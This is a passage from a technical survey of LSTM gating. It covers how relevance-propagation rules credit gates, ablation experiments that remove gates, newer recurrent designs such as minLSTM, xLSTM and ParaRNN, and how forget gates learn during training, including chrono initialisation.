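Equal sharing doesn't fix this, because the forget gate's product at "but" is 0 × 1 = 0, which leaves no credit to share. Every rule in the first table has the same problem with a fully closed gate. To give "but" any credit, we have to compare the gate's value with what it would otherwise have been. If the Shapley calculation starts from an open gate and an empty cell, it gives the gate −0.5 and the stored praise +0.5.

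The rules do differ when a word or event opens a gate. In their chapter, Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the final reward in a simple game, where coins add to the reward only if the player has already collected a money bag. The network learned to count coins in a cell whose input gate opened once the player had the bag. The signal-only rule gave the bag no relevance, while equal sharing and the proportional rule both gave it some.

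Suppose the player collects the bag and then three coins, so that the counter reaches 3. Signal only gives each coin 1 and the bag 0. Equal sharing gives each coin 0.5 and leaves 1.5 for the input gate, which can pass it back to the bag. Without the bag, the prediction would have been 0, so the signal-only rule misses the event on which the whole reward depends. (This LSTM had no forget gates, so equal sharing did not lose credit at every step as it would in a standard one.)

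The signal-only rule does catch some negations. Arras and colleagues averaged its scores over 213 phrases like "not good" that their sentiment classifier labelled negative. On average, the negation scored 2.5 in favour of the negative label and the positive word scored −1.4. In that network, negations evidently affect the prediction through the candidates as well as the gates. The scores don't measure the size of the effect through the gates.

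A low score is therefore ambiguous. The same classifier mislabelled "it never fails to engage us", and the researchers concluded from the relevance scores that it hadn't taken "never" into account. The wrong label makes their conclusion plausible, but "never" could have scored just as low if it had acted only on a gate.

### Explaining the gate separately

Defenders of the signal-only rule can reply that a gate's value can be explained separately. In "great but dull", we could run LRP backwards from the weighted sum inside the forget gate, and the credit would go to "but". In the agreement network, doing this for the gates of unit 776 should lead back to unit 1150, if that unit controls them. *Playing the network backward* (2026) similarly calls its decision to hold attention weights and gates fixed "a modeling assumption about the explanation question".

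This is a good answer to the charge that the rule is wrong, but it makes the explanation much harder to use. A layer of 650 units has 1,950 gate values at every word, and a researcher has to know which of them to investigate. The separate explanations also don't combine into one set of word scores, so we would learn that "but" closed the gate and that "dull" supplied the −1, but we couldn't compare their importance. Anyone who reports signal-only scores should therefore say that the scores take the gates as given.

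*RUDDER* (2018), a method for assigning credit to earlier actions in reinforcement learning, changes the network instead. It describes an LSTM with every forget gate fixed at 1. Outside input reaches a cell only through the candidate, and the gates receive only the outputs of other cells. This makes LRP simpler to apply, but an input can still act through a gate by way of another cell. The money bag did so in the coin game, where the network had a similar design.

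### The same choice in newer models

The signal-only rule is still used for recurrent networks. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026) applies it to GRU gates and gives the same reason, that a gate controls information but is not information itself.

Transformers raise the same problem because self-attention multiplies vectors called values by attention weights, which set how much each word's value counts. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that treating the weights as constants is equivalent to the signal-only rule for LSTMs. A newer method, AttnLRP, uses equal sharing instead.

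*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the credit each factor gets under equal sharing depends on how a program groups a multiplication. For example, the factors 2, 3 and 4 get 6, 6 and 12 if the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4), although the product is 24 both times. The signal-only rule avoids this problem when it is clear which factor is the signal, and *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) adopts the rule partly for that reason.

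You and colleagues also compared both methods with the effect of removing each word from BERT's input. On short film reviews, scores that credited only the values had a correlation of 0.52 with this effect, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the product rule, because AttnLRP also passes credit back through the function that computes the attention weights, a step that You and colleagues blame for much of the error.

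Equal sharing does better in Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023. Mamba has input-dependent parameters that control what its state keeps and takes in, and a separate gate that multiplies the result. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) treats the parameters as constants but splits credit equally between the gate and the result it multiplies. Giving the gate no credit lowered the paper's measure of how well explanations match the model's behaviour from 1.978 to 1.577 on film reviews and from 4.715 to 3.592 on images.

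This is the reverse of the LSTM result, but the two kinds of gate do different things. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced the design, distinguishes gates that control what enters a recurrent state from the looser modern use of "gate" for almost any multiplication. Mamba's separate gate is of the looser kind. Its values can fall outside the range 0 to 1, and it acts once per layer instead of repeatedly on a stored value, so sharing credit equally doesn't reduce a memory's credit at every step.

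*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) shares credit equally at the gated neurons of current language models, whose gates are also of the looser kind. It holds attention weights constant, so it follows both rules when explaining a single model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also shares credit equally at these gates.

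## What happens when gates or other parts are removed before training?

Attribution methods divide up the credit for a single prediction. Researchers can measure how much a gate contributes to overall performance by training an LSTM without it from scratch and comparing it with a complete one.

Disabling a gate in a trained network shows whether that network relies on the gate, but not whether an LSTM could learn to work without it. Suppose a network clears its quotation cell at the closing quotation mark by shutting the forget gate. If we force that gate to stay at 1, the cell will keep marking an open quotation for the rest of the text. But a network trained from the start with its forget gates fixed at 1 could learn to clear the cell another way, by writing −1 at the closing mark to cancel the stored 1.

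The same goes for single units. Zeroing unit 776 badly damaged agreement in the English language model, but a model trained with 649 units per layer instead of 650 would almost certainly have learned agreement just as well.

### Removing one part at a time

In the largest study of this kind, *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared a standard LSTM with peephole connections to eight variants, each with a single change. They removed a gate by fixing it at 1. Their LSTM without a forget gate therefore never discards anything, like the 1997 design, so this variant tests whether a network needs to forget, not whether it needs to remember.

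Greff and colleagues used three datasets. In the first, the network labels each short frame of recorded speech with one of 61 speech sounds. In the second, it turns pen movements into written characters, and in the third, it predicts the next notes in chorales by Bach. For each combination of design and dataset, they ran 200 trials with randomly chosen settings, including the learning rate and a layer size between 20 and 200 units. The 5,400 runs took almost 15 years of computing time on a single processor. They then compared the best 20 trials of each variant with the best 20 of the standard LSTM, so that each design was judged with settings that suited it.

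| Change | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | worse | worse | worse |
| No tanh between cell and hidden state | worse | worse | worse |
| No input gate | worse | worse | no significant change |
| No output gate | worse | worse | no significant change |
| No tanh on the candidate | worse | worse | no significant change |
| Input gate tied to the forget gate (f = 1 − i) | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |
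| No peepholes | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |
| Gates also receive the previous gate values | no significant change | no significant change | worse |

The second row shows that gates aren't the only parts that matter. Greff and colleagues suggest that the tanh keeps a growing cell value from spreading through the network and destabilising training. This would also explain why tying the gates does so little harm. If the candidate stays at 0.5 for 40 steps and both gates are at 1, an ordinary cell grows from 0 to 20. With tied gates it can never exceed 0.5, because the new value is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate.

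Tying the gates removes the LSTM's ability to count by adding 1 at each step. These three tasks evidently don't depend much on counting, but a task with nested brackets might have given a different result. A change with no statistically significant effect may also still have a small one, since comparing 20 trials with 20 others could miss it.

Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, removed gates from LSTMs and tested the resulting networks on different tasks. In the arithmetic task, the network reads a sum or difference of two numbers of up to eight digits each, with random letters mixed in, and produces the answer digit by digit. In the XML task, it predicts the next character of nested tags, so it has to remember the name of each open tag until the tag closes. In the third task, it predicts the next word in the Penn Treebank.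 The table shows accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which gives perplexity for larger models trained with dropout. Dropout randomly turns off units during training to reduce overfitting.

| Network | Arithmetic | XML | Penn Treebank | Penn Treebank, perplexity with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.2 | 42.5 | 8.9 | 81.4 |
| No forget gate | 29.3 | 23.4 | 8.8 | 100.8 |
| No input gate | 75.1 | 41.4 | 8.7 | 85.1 |
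| No output gate | 86.7 | 42.1 | 8.9 | 82.3 |
| Plain recurrent network | 29.5 | 32.1 | 8.8 | 97.7 |

Without a forget gate, the LSTM did no better than a plain recurrent network on arithmetic and did worse than one on XML. Removing the output gate made little difference, and removing the input gate hurt performance mainly on arithmetic.

The forget gate seems to matter for language modelling too, although Jozefowicz and colleagues describe it as "extremely significant on all problems except language modelling". In the larger models, removing it raises perplexity from 81.4 to 100.8, which is worse than the plain network's. The third column seems to support the exception, but all five networks score almost the same there, so those scores don't show which designs are better.

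The results on music were again different. On one of two music datasets, with dropout, the LSTM without an input gate and the LSTM without an output gate both did better than the other eight designs tested. The small network in the brain-recording study also did well with its forget gates fixed at 1.

### A network with only a forget gate

If the forget gate is so important, perhaps it is the only gate an LSTM needs. Neither 2015 study tried this, but van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate*, did. In its basic form, their network is:

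```
fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)
cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) ⊙ gₜ
hₜ = cₜ
```

It has half as many learned numbers as an LSTM of the same size. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits, given one pixel at a time over 784 steps; on the same digits with the pixels in a fixed scrambled order; and on recordings of single heartbeats, which it sorted into four types. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent.

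| Network | Digits | Scrambled digits | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate only | 99.0 | 92.5 | 89.4 |
| LSTM | 98.5 | 91.0 | 87.4 |
| Plain recurrent network | 10.8 | 67.8 | 73.5 |

"Forget gate only" is slightly misleading, because this gate also controls writing. The update is the same as a GRU's, where the gate has another name. The experiment therefore shows that one gate is enough to control both forgetting and writing on these tasks, but it does not show that a network can work without control over what it writes.

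Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby also found it helpful to write slightly more than the gate removes. If s is the input to the sigmoid, the network keeps σ(s) of the old value and writes 1 − σ(s − 1) of the candidate. At s = 0 it keeps 0.5 and writes 0.73. The share it writes is always less than e times the share it removes, so the cell value stays between about −2.7 and 2.7. This may be why the network works without the tanh between cell and hidden state, which the standard LSTM needed.

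Part of the half-point gap in the first column may come from the starting values of the forget-gate biases. Both networks started with values chosen for long sequences. On the unscrambled digits, these made the LSTM's training more reliable but lowered its best accuracy.

The tasks also suit a network without an output gate. Each image or heartbeat needs only one answer, at the end, so there are no earlier predictions for a stored value to disturb. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby expected the LSTM to do better at next-word prediction, where the network has to answer at every step. The 2015 results suggest that the output gate adds little there either, since removing it raised perplexity by less than one point. Wu and King also found in 2016 that a similarly reduced LSTM matched the full one at speech synthesis, which requires an output at every frame.

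### The cell as a weighted sum

These studies leave every candidate dependent on the previous hidden state. To see what happens when a network loses that connection, it helps to expand the cell equation step by step. For one unit that starts at zero:

```
c₁ = i₁g₁
c₂ = f₂c₁ + i₂g₂ = f₂i₁g₁ + i₂g₂
c₃ = f₃c₂ + i₃g₃ = f₃f₂i₁g₁ + f₃i₂g₂ + i₃g₃
```

This is the sum given earlier, in which a candidate's weight is its own input gate times every later forget gate.

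In the following example, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.8.

| Step | Input gate | Candidate | Weight at step 3 | Contribution to c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 | −0.518 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to −0.178. Working forwards gives the same answer, with c₁ = −0.72, c₂ = −0.598 and c₃ = −0.178. The oldest candidate still has the largest weight because the input gate let most of it in and the later forget gates stayed high.

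The three weights add up to 1.228, so the cell holds a weighted sum rather than an average. With tied gates, the weights would add up to 1 − f₁f₂f₃, which is always below 1.

Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, point out that self-attention, like an LSTM, computes a weighted sum over the words so far. But an LSTM computes separate weights for every unit, and a word's weight can only stay the same or fall at later steps, because no forget gate value exceeds 1. A transformer can give a word almost no weight at one step and a large weight ten steps later.

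In an ordinary LSTM, the formula doesn't separate the contributions of different words, because the third candidate depends on h₂ and so can carry information about the first two words. A small weight on g₁ therefore doesn't mean that the first word has little influence on the cell.

### Candidates that see only the current word

Levy and colleagues removed this dependence in their first variant, where the candidate is the input vector times a matrix, without the hidden state or the tanh. In the first layer, each word then has a fixed set of candidate values. The second variant also has no output gate. In the third, the candidates and all the gates depend only on the current input. The last network has no gates.

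| Network | Penn Treebank, medium (perplexity) | Penn Treebank, large (perplexity) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 38.19 |
| Candidates from the current word alone | 80.5 | 76.0 | 37.84 |
| The same, without an output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 | 38.36 |
| Candidates and gates from the current word alone | 83.3 | 82.9 | 36.98 |
| No gates | 140.9 | 126.1 | 26.52 |

Computing the candidates from the current input alone improved both language models and lowered the translation score by only 0.35 BLEU. It raised accuracy on grammatical parsing from 90.6% to 90.8%. In question answering, one system improved slightly and another got slightly worse.

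When every candidate depends only on the current word, earlier words can affect the sum only through the gates. The gates must therefore compute how much each word should count, given the words before it, which is a large part of modelling language. The usual account, in which candidates supply the content and gates merely control its flow, understates the gates' role.

In a single layer of the first variant, "boys" and "cars" in "The boys near the cars" can both produce the same candidate value for "plural". A unit that tracks grammatical number can still store only the one from "boys", because its input gate depends on the previous hidden state and can close once the network has read a subject. A single layer of the third variant can't do this, because the input gate for "cars" is the same wherever the word appears.

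Word order still matters in the third variant, because a later word's forget gate scales what earlier words added to the cell. Suppose word A adds 1 and has a forget gate of 0.5, while word B adds −1 and has a forget gate of 1. The sequence A, B ends at 1 − 1 = 0, and the sequence B, A ends at −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. But each word multiplies the cell's earlier contents by its own fixed factor, whatever those contents are.

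The third variant shows how much it helps to let gates depend on context. Compared with the first variant, perplexity rises by 2.8 points in the medium language model and 6.9 in the large one, and BLEU falls by 0.86. This decline in performance is far smaller than the drop to the last row.

In that last row, Levy and colleagues removed the memory cell along with the gates, leaving a plain recurrent network. Fixing the gates at 1 would instead have left a cell that added up all its candidates without forgetting. The jump from 83.9 to 140.9 therefore measures the combined effect of losing the gates and the additive cell, and we can't tell from it how much either contributes alone. The paper's conclusions reflect this ambiguity, giving the main credit to the gates in one place and to the additive connection from one cell state to the next in another.

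There are other reasons to interpret the table cautiously. "The current word alone" is strictly true only of the first layer. The translation system and the parser stack several layers that run in both directions, so a candidate in a higher layer gets plenty of context from the layer below. In the translation system, the researchers changed only the half that processes the English sentence, not the half that produces the German one. They ran the complete LSTM five times for each task but report only one figure for each reduced version.

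The reduced networks were at a disadvantage in one respect, because they used settings that other researchers had tuned for the LSTM. The only exception was one learning rate in the translation network without gates. This disadvantage makes the first variant's good results more convincing.

A bigger limitation is that average scores can hide rare failures. In ordinary text, few words are verbs separated from their subject by a noun of the other number, like "are" in "the keys to the cabinet are". A network could get much worse at predicting these verbs with almost no change in perplexity. Levy and colleagues did not test agreement, so we don't know whether their reduced networks could still get these verbs right.

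The results also do not show that an ordinary LSTM leaves context out of its candidates, because they come from separately trained networks whose candidates could not include context. A complete LSTM may use context in its candidates, and we would have to inspect or alter them to find out.

### Why newer designs cut the gates off from the past

Designers of later gated networks have had a practical reason to stop gates from depending on the hidden state, which is the speed of training. An LSTM has to finish step 99 before it can compute the gates for step 100. If the gates and candidates depend only on the inputs, the network can compute all of them at once, and the cell update becomes

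```
vₜ = aₜ vₜ₋₁ + bₜ
```

with every a and b known in advance. Two such steps combine into one of the same form:

```
v₂ = a₂(a₁v₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)v₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)
```

A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. This method, called a parallel scan, handles 4,096 steps in about 12 rounds.

Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, used this to design minLSTM. They removed the hidden state from the gates and candidates, then both tanh functions, and finally the output gate. The cell and hidden state are then the same vector, so only one remains:

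```
fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + b_f)
iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + b_i)
gₜ = W_g xₜ + b_g
hₜ = (fₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ) / (fₜ + iₜ)
```

The division makes the kept and written shares add up to 1 in each coordinate. Feng and colleagues treat it as an option for tasks where the state shouldn't grow with the length of the sequence. On sequences of 4,096 steps, a training step was 1,361 times faster than with an LSTM written in the same unoptimised way, though it used about 88% more memory.

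Their experiments also show that a single layer does poorly at selective copying when its gates can't respond to earlier items. In this task, the network has to remember certain items in a sequence and ignore the rest. One layer of minLSTM scored 37.6%, two layers 85.7% and three layers 96.0%. The second layer's gates receive the first layer's output, which does depend on earlier items, so stacking layers restores some of the missing context.

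The evidence for minLSTM on text is limited. When trained to predict characters in Shakespeare, it reached a test loss of 1.555, compared with 1.547 for a transformer and 1.575 for Mamba. The dataset is small, and Feng and colleagues say they lacked the hardware for larger experiments.

### What xLSTM kept

Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Hochreiter, introduced two kinds of cell in *xLSTM*. The sLSTM cell keeps the connections from the hidden state to the candidate and the gates, while the mLSTM cell drops them so that it can be trained in parallel. Both still have input, forget and output gates.

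Both also replace the sigmoid in the input gate with an exponential, so the gate can go far above 1. To keep the result in range, sLSTM divides the cell by the sum of all the weights so far. Suppose the cell holds one item with a weight of 1, and a more important item arrives with an input gate of e³, about 20. Even if the forget gate stays at 1, the large input gate reduces the old item to about 5% of what the network gets out of the cell.

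In mLSTM, the memory is a matrix C, updated by

```
Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ kₜ vₜᵀ
```

Here v is a vector to store and k is a "key" to find it by. To retrieve an item, the network multiplies the matrix by a "query" vector. Every stored v then contributes in proportion to its gate weight and to how well its key matches the query. An item's gate weight can still only fall, but its contribution can rise again if a later query matches its key better. This removes one of the differences from self-attention.

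It also makes the memory less suitable for studying unit by unit. *xLSTM 7B* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter version in which one forget-gate value scales a whole matrix of 256 by 512 numbers. Because all the numbers are scaled equally, forgetting doesn't favour any particular set of axes, as it does in an ordinary LSTM.

The 2024 paper directly tests the forget and input gates. The researchers trained mLSTM language models with about 400 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of text, varying which gates could respond to the input.

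| Forget and input gates | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Both fixed at 1 | training failed |
| Both fixed, with forget values from 0.95 to 0.998 | 13.95 |
| Only the input gate learned | 13.69 |
| Only the forget gate learned | 13.58 |
| Both learned | 13.43 |

The model needed some forgetting, but a fixed rate of decay was enough to get most of the performance. Even with both gates fixed, the model did better than a transformer of similar size, which scored 14.25. Learned gates matter less here than in the older experiments, probably because keys, queries and many stacked layers give the model other ways to use context.

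How much a gate helps also depends on the test. In the seven-billion-parameter design, learning the input gate instead of fixing it made only a slight difference on standard benchmarks, but *xLSTM 7B* reports a significant improvement on tasks with very long texts.

Short artificial tasks can reveal a missing ability that average language performance conceals. *xLSTM* reports a clear case using the parity task, in which a network has to say whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. Each 1 should flip the stored answer, so the update has to depend on what the network already holds. A forget gate between 0 and 1 can shrink a value but can't reverse its sign. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ordinary LSTM and a network of sLSTM cells both scored 1.0, while a network of mLSTM cells scored 0.04. Yet the mLSTM network was slightly better at predicting text than a network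 that mixed mLSTM and sLSTM cells, with a perplexity of 13.43 compared with 13.48.

### Bringing the past back

Two more recent designs restore some of the lost connections. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter LSTM whose gates and candidates again depend on the previous state. To avoid computing the states one by one, their method guesses the states at all steps, replaces the update with a linear approximation around that guess, and solves the approximation with a parallel scan. Three rounds were enough in their experiments. The model's perplexity was comparable to that of transformers and Mamba2 models of similar size.

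The table compares the designs. All of them have a forget gate.

| Design | Past state affects candidates | Past state affects gates | Input gate | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | yes | yes | separate | yes |
| Forget gate only (2018) | yes | yes | tied to forget gate | no |
| minLSTM | no | no | separate, or scaled with forget gate | no |
| sLSTM | yes | yes | exponential | yes |
| mLSTM | no | no | exponential | yes |
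| ParaRNN's LSTM | within each unit | within each unit | tied to forget gate | yes |

The restriction in the last row matters for the circuit found in the English language model. To keep the calculations manageable, Danieli and colleagues let each unit's gates and candidate depend on that unit's own past, but not on other units in the layer. A unit that tracks whether the verb is still to come could then set the gates of a number unit only if it were in a lower layer. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) criticise this restriction for substantially reducing what the network can compute.

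In M²RNN, the design by Mishra and colleagues, the forget gate depends only on the input, while a nonlinear update of the state depends on the past. This is the opposite of the first variant of Levy and colleagues, where the gates depend on the past and the candidates don't. M²RNN tracked the order of three shuffled objects perfectly, even in sequences longer than those in its training data. When it was combined with attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter language model, perplexity was 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than with a comparable design that used a linear update, and the recurrent layers needed a third of the memory. Mishra and colleagues argue that older networks such as the LSTM fell behind in language modelling mainly because their states were too small, not because their updates were nonlinear.

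## How do gates come to play their roles during training?

A network has to learn useful values for its gates, whatever its design allows them to do. Fan and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that the usual account of the LSTM leaves out this step. A forget gate near 1 lets errors pass back over long gaps without fading, but the network computes the gate from the current input and the previous hidden state. Training therefore has to find the right gate values by sending errors back through recurrent steps in which they do fade.

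If a recurrent network can bridge long gaps because its gates have the right values, we still have to explain how it learned those values. Fan and colleagues call this a homunculus problem, after theories of vision that put a little man inside the head to look at the images from the eyes but leave unexplained how the little man sees.

### The signal that reaches a forget gate

Training adjusts a gate according to how much a small change in its value would change the loss L, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For the forget gate, with everything else at that step held fixed, the cell equation gives

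```
∂L/∂fₜ = ∂L/∂cₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁
```

The forget gate's training signal is the gradient of the loss with respect to the new cell value, multiplied by the old cell value. If either factor is close to zero, training hardly changes the gate.

Suppose a unit stores something at the start of a gap of 100 steps, the network needs it at the end, and the forget gate is at 0.73 throughout. Early in the gap, the cell still holds much of the stored value, but the loss hardly depends on the cell, because every later step will multiply its contents by 0.73. Late in the gap, the loss depends strongly on the cell, but the stored value has almost gone. Along the direct path from cell to cell, the two effects multiply to the same factor at every step, 0.73⁹⁹ or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. So there is no point in the gap at which the forget gate gets a useful signal about the stored value. (Errors can also travel through the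 hidden state, but they tend to fade there as they do in a plain recurrent network.)

Very high gate values cause a different difficulty, because the gate's weights act through a sigmoid whose slope is f(1 − f), only about 0.001 when f is 0.999. Ohno, Kanai and Ida (2022) studied this in *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks*, using a simplified problem in which one unit has to keep a stored value of 1 for k steps, with a constant forget value f and no new input. The loss is the share of the value that the unit loses, 1 − fᵏ. As the sigmoid's input rises, this loss falls at a rate of k fᵏ(1 − f). The table shows this rate for 100 steps.

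| Forget value | Number inside the sigmoid | Left after 100 steps | Learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | effectively nothing | 4 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 0.73 | 1 | effectively nothing | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.88 | 2 | 0.0003% | 0.00004 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 99% | 0.01 |

The signal is strongest at f = k/(k + 1), here about 0.99. If the forget value starts far below that, training makes little progress. Above it, training continues in the right direction but slows down. Ohno and colleagues proved that 1 − f shrinks only in inverse proportion to training time, so each further 9 after the decimal point in f eventually takes about ten times as long as the one before.

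Their remedy is a gate function that flattens out faster than the sigmoid. It works because a smaller input is enough to bring the gate close to 1. An ordinary gate reaches 0.999 at an input of 6.9, but applying the function sinh before the sigmoid lowers that to about 2.6. LSTMs with this gate did better than ordinary ones on tasks with very long gaps.

The training signal can still vanish when the gates don't depend on the hidden state, as in minLSTM. Fan and colleagues show that the signal for an early gate contains the product of all the later retention values, so it shrinks exponentially if those values all stay below some fixed number less than 1.

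More data of the same kind only slowly extends the distance over which a network can learn. In *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Livi (2025) asks how many training sequences it takes for the signal from a given distance to stand out from the noise. In this theory, if the signal halves with every ten extra steps, reaching ten steps further takes four times as many sequences when the noise is Gaussian, and more when extreme values are common. Livi concludes that making the signal fade more slowly extends a network's reach more than adding data does.

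### Learning from short gaps

An LSTM uses the same gate weights at every step, so whatever it learns over a short gap also changes how it handles a long one. Fan and colleagues used this to design their experiments.

Each sequence in their main task contains two informative tokens, either both from the pair 0 and 1 or both from the pair 2 and 3. All other tokens are random filler. The network has to identify the pair and whether the two tokens are the same, which makes four possible answers. In every test sequence, the informative tokens are the first and the last, so the network has to retain the first one across the whole sequence. A network that did not retain it could still identify the pair from the last token and guess whether the two match, which would give 50% accuracy.

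The LSTMs had ten units and 1,000 training sequences for each answer. When every training sequence had the long gap, accuracy fell to about 50% as the sequences grew longer. Fan and colleagues then changed 20% of the training sequences so that both informative tokens were among the last ten. Average accuracy on the long-gap tests stayed at about 90% or higher at every length they tried. The same change hardly helped a plain recurrent network, even one with 24 units. The gates therefore helped only when the network could learn to use them from the training data.

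Next, they gave short-gap examples only for the pair 2 and 3. Accuracy on that pair stayed above about 90%. Accuracy on the pair 0 and 1, which appeared in training only with long gaps, rose to roughly 70–85% on longer sequences. Reversing the roles of the two pairs gave a similar result. Fan and colleagues suggest that both pairs require the network to leave its memory unchanged at filler tokens, but that it has to learn separately how to write each informative token.

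A test with a simpler version of the task supports this reading. With sequences of 100 tokens, the short examples helped most when the informative tokens were in a final stretch of intermediate length. A very short stretch has little filler between those tokens for the network to learn to ignore, while a long one brings back the original problem.

Fan and colleagues also recorded the average forget gate value across all units, for each kind of token, in two LSTMs trained on this simpler task. In the network that learned with short examples, the average at filler tokens rose during training, as the usual account would predict. But they warn that this average "does not determine whether the state is preserved", because the input gate and the candidate also change the cell.

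They therefore also measured how far the hidden state moved at each token. In the successful network, it came to move less at fillers than at informative tokens. This is better evidence of selective memory, but the hidden state doesn't show changes in the cell when the output gate is closed. A more direct test would be to replace the first token, much as Chien and colleagues replaced earlier text, and track the resulting difference in the cell.

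Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated the causal roles of these changes. The causal role of the gradients is also unresolved. In a GRU that failed on sequences of 100 tokens, the largest gradient they recorded at the earliest positions was about 10⁻¹². In one that succeeded with short examples, it was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Stronger gradients could have produced the solution, but a network that has learned to preserve its state will also have stronger gradients. Fan and colleagues suggest intervening on the learned gates to find out which behaviours account for the success.

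Easy examples don't always teach a rule that transfers. In one experiment in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, an opening symbol predicted a closing symbol a fixed number of steps later. The LSTM learned this link sooner when the sequences between the two symbols also occurred often elsewhere in the training text, but it then predicted the closing symbol poorly across unfamiliar sequences. The 2026 task used random filler, so the network had no fixed phrases to rely on, which may be why its solution transferred so well.

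The gates' starting values may also explain part of the failure on long gaps. Fan and colleagues started the LSTM's gate biases at random values between about −0.32 and 0.32, so the forget gates began near 0.5, the first row of the table. Without short examples, Mamba and xLSTM did much better than the LSTM, averaging above 80% on the simpler task. Fan and colleagues don't settle why, but both models had their own schemes for starting values. Mamba's time steps, for example, started between 0.001 and 0.1, which makes its state change slowly from the start.

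### Starting values from stretched time

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, asked what a recurrent network needs to handle the same data at a different speed. Their theoretical argument led to a method for choosing an LSTM's starting values.

Suppose every character of a text arrives four times in a row. A plain recurrent network replaces its whole state at each step, so it now changes four times too often. To behave as before, it should move only about a quarter of the way to its new state each time:

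```
hₜ = (1 − α) hₜ₋₁ + α tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b),   with α = 1/4
```

If the speed varies, α has to vary with it, and the network has to learn the right value from the data. This learned α is a gate. The update has the same form as that of an LSTM cell with tied gates, where the forget gate is 1 − α and the input gate is α. Each unit can have its own α, so different units can follow different timescales.

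This derivation gives another account of the same multiplication, in which the forget gate sets a unit's time scale and the unit retains information for roughly 1/α steps. The argument doesn't produce an output gate, so it covers only part of the LSTM. It also works only for slowing down, because a network that takes one step per input can't track all the changes if too much happens between inputs.

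Tallec and Ollivier tested the idea on a task where the network must output the previous character of a random sequence. They stretched the sequence by repeating each character either a fixed or a random number of times. Plain recurrent networks did badly once the stretching was moderate. Networks with a constant α for each unit solved the task only with fixed stretching, while networks with gates solved it with both kinds.

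The same argument gives starting biases for an LSTM. If the longest gap in the data is about T_max steps, Tallec and Ollivier draw a number u for each unit, uniformly between 1 and T_max − 1, and set

```
b_f = log u        b_i = −log u
```

Setting the biases this way is called chrono initialisation. When only these biases act, the forget gate starts at u/(u + 1) and the input gate at 1/(u + 1). A unit with u = 99 therefore keeps 99% of its value at each step and adds 1% of its candidate. The more common forget biases of 1 and 2 give memories of only about 4 and 8 steps. In the simplified problem with a gap of k steps, a unit with u = k starts where the learning signal is strongest.

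In *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026) give a reason to lower the input gates as well. They calculated how large an untrained network's random recurrent weights can be before its activity, without any input, becomes chaotic instead of dying out. With chrono initialisation and output gates at 0.5, the limit is 2 in their units, however long the timescales, because the forget and input gates initially add up to 1. With forget gates at 0.99 and input gates still at 0.5, the same formula would give a limit of only 0.04. The calculation describes a network at the start of training, and they did not train any recurrent weights.

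In tests with 128-unit LSTMs, chrono initialisation made training about seven times faster than a forget bias of 1 on an addition task with 750 steps. It made little difference on text. For predicting characters from Wikipedia, Tallec and Ollivier report a compression rate of 1.37, compared with 1.38 for the standard bias (lower is better), and they suspect that short gaps dominate this task. Gu and colleagues found no benefit for predicting words. When they chose biases by a rule based on layer size, perplexity rose from 35.8 to 36.4, and the best hand-picked T_max only brought it back to 35.8.

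### Chrono initialisation in 720 runs

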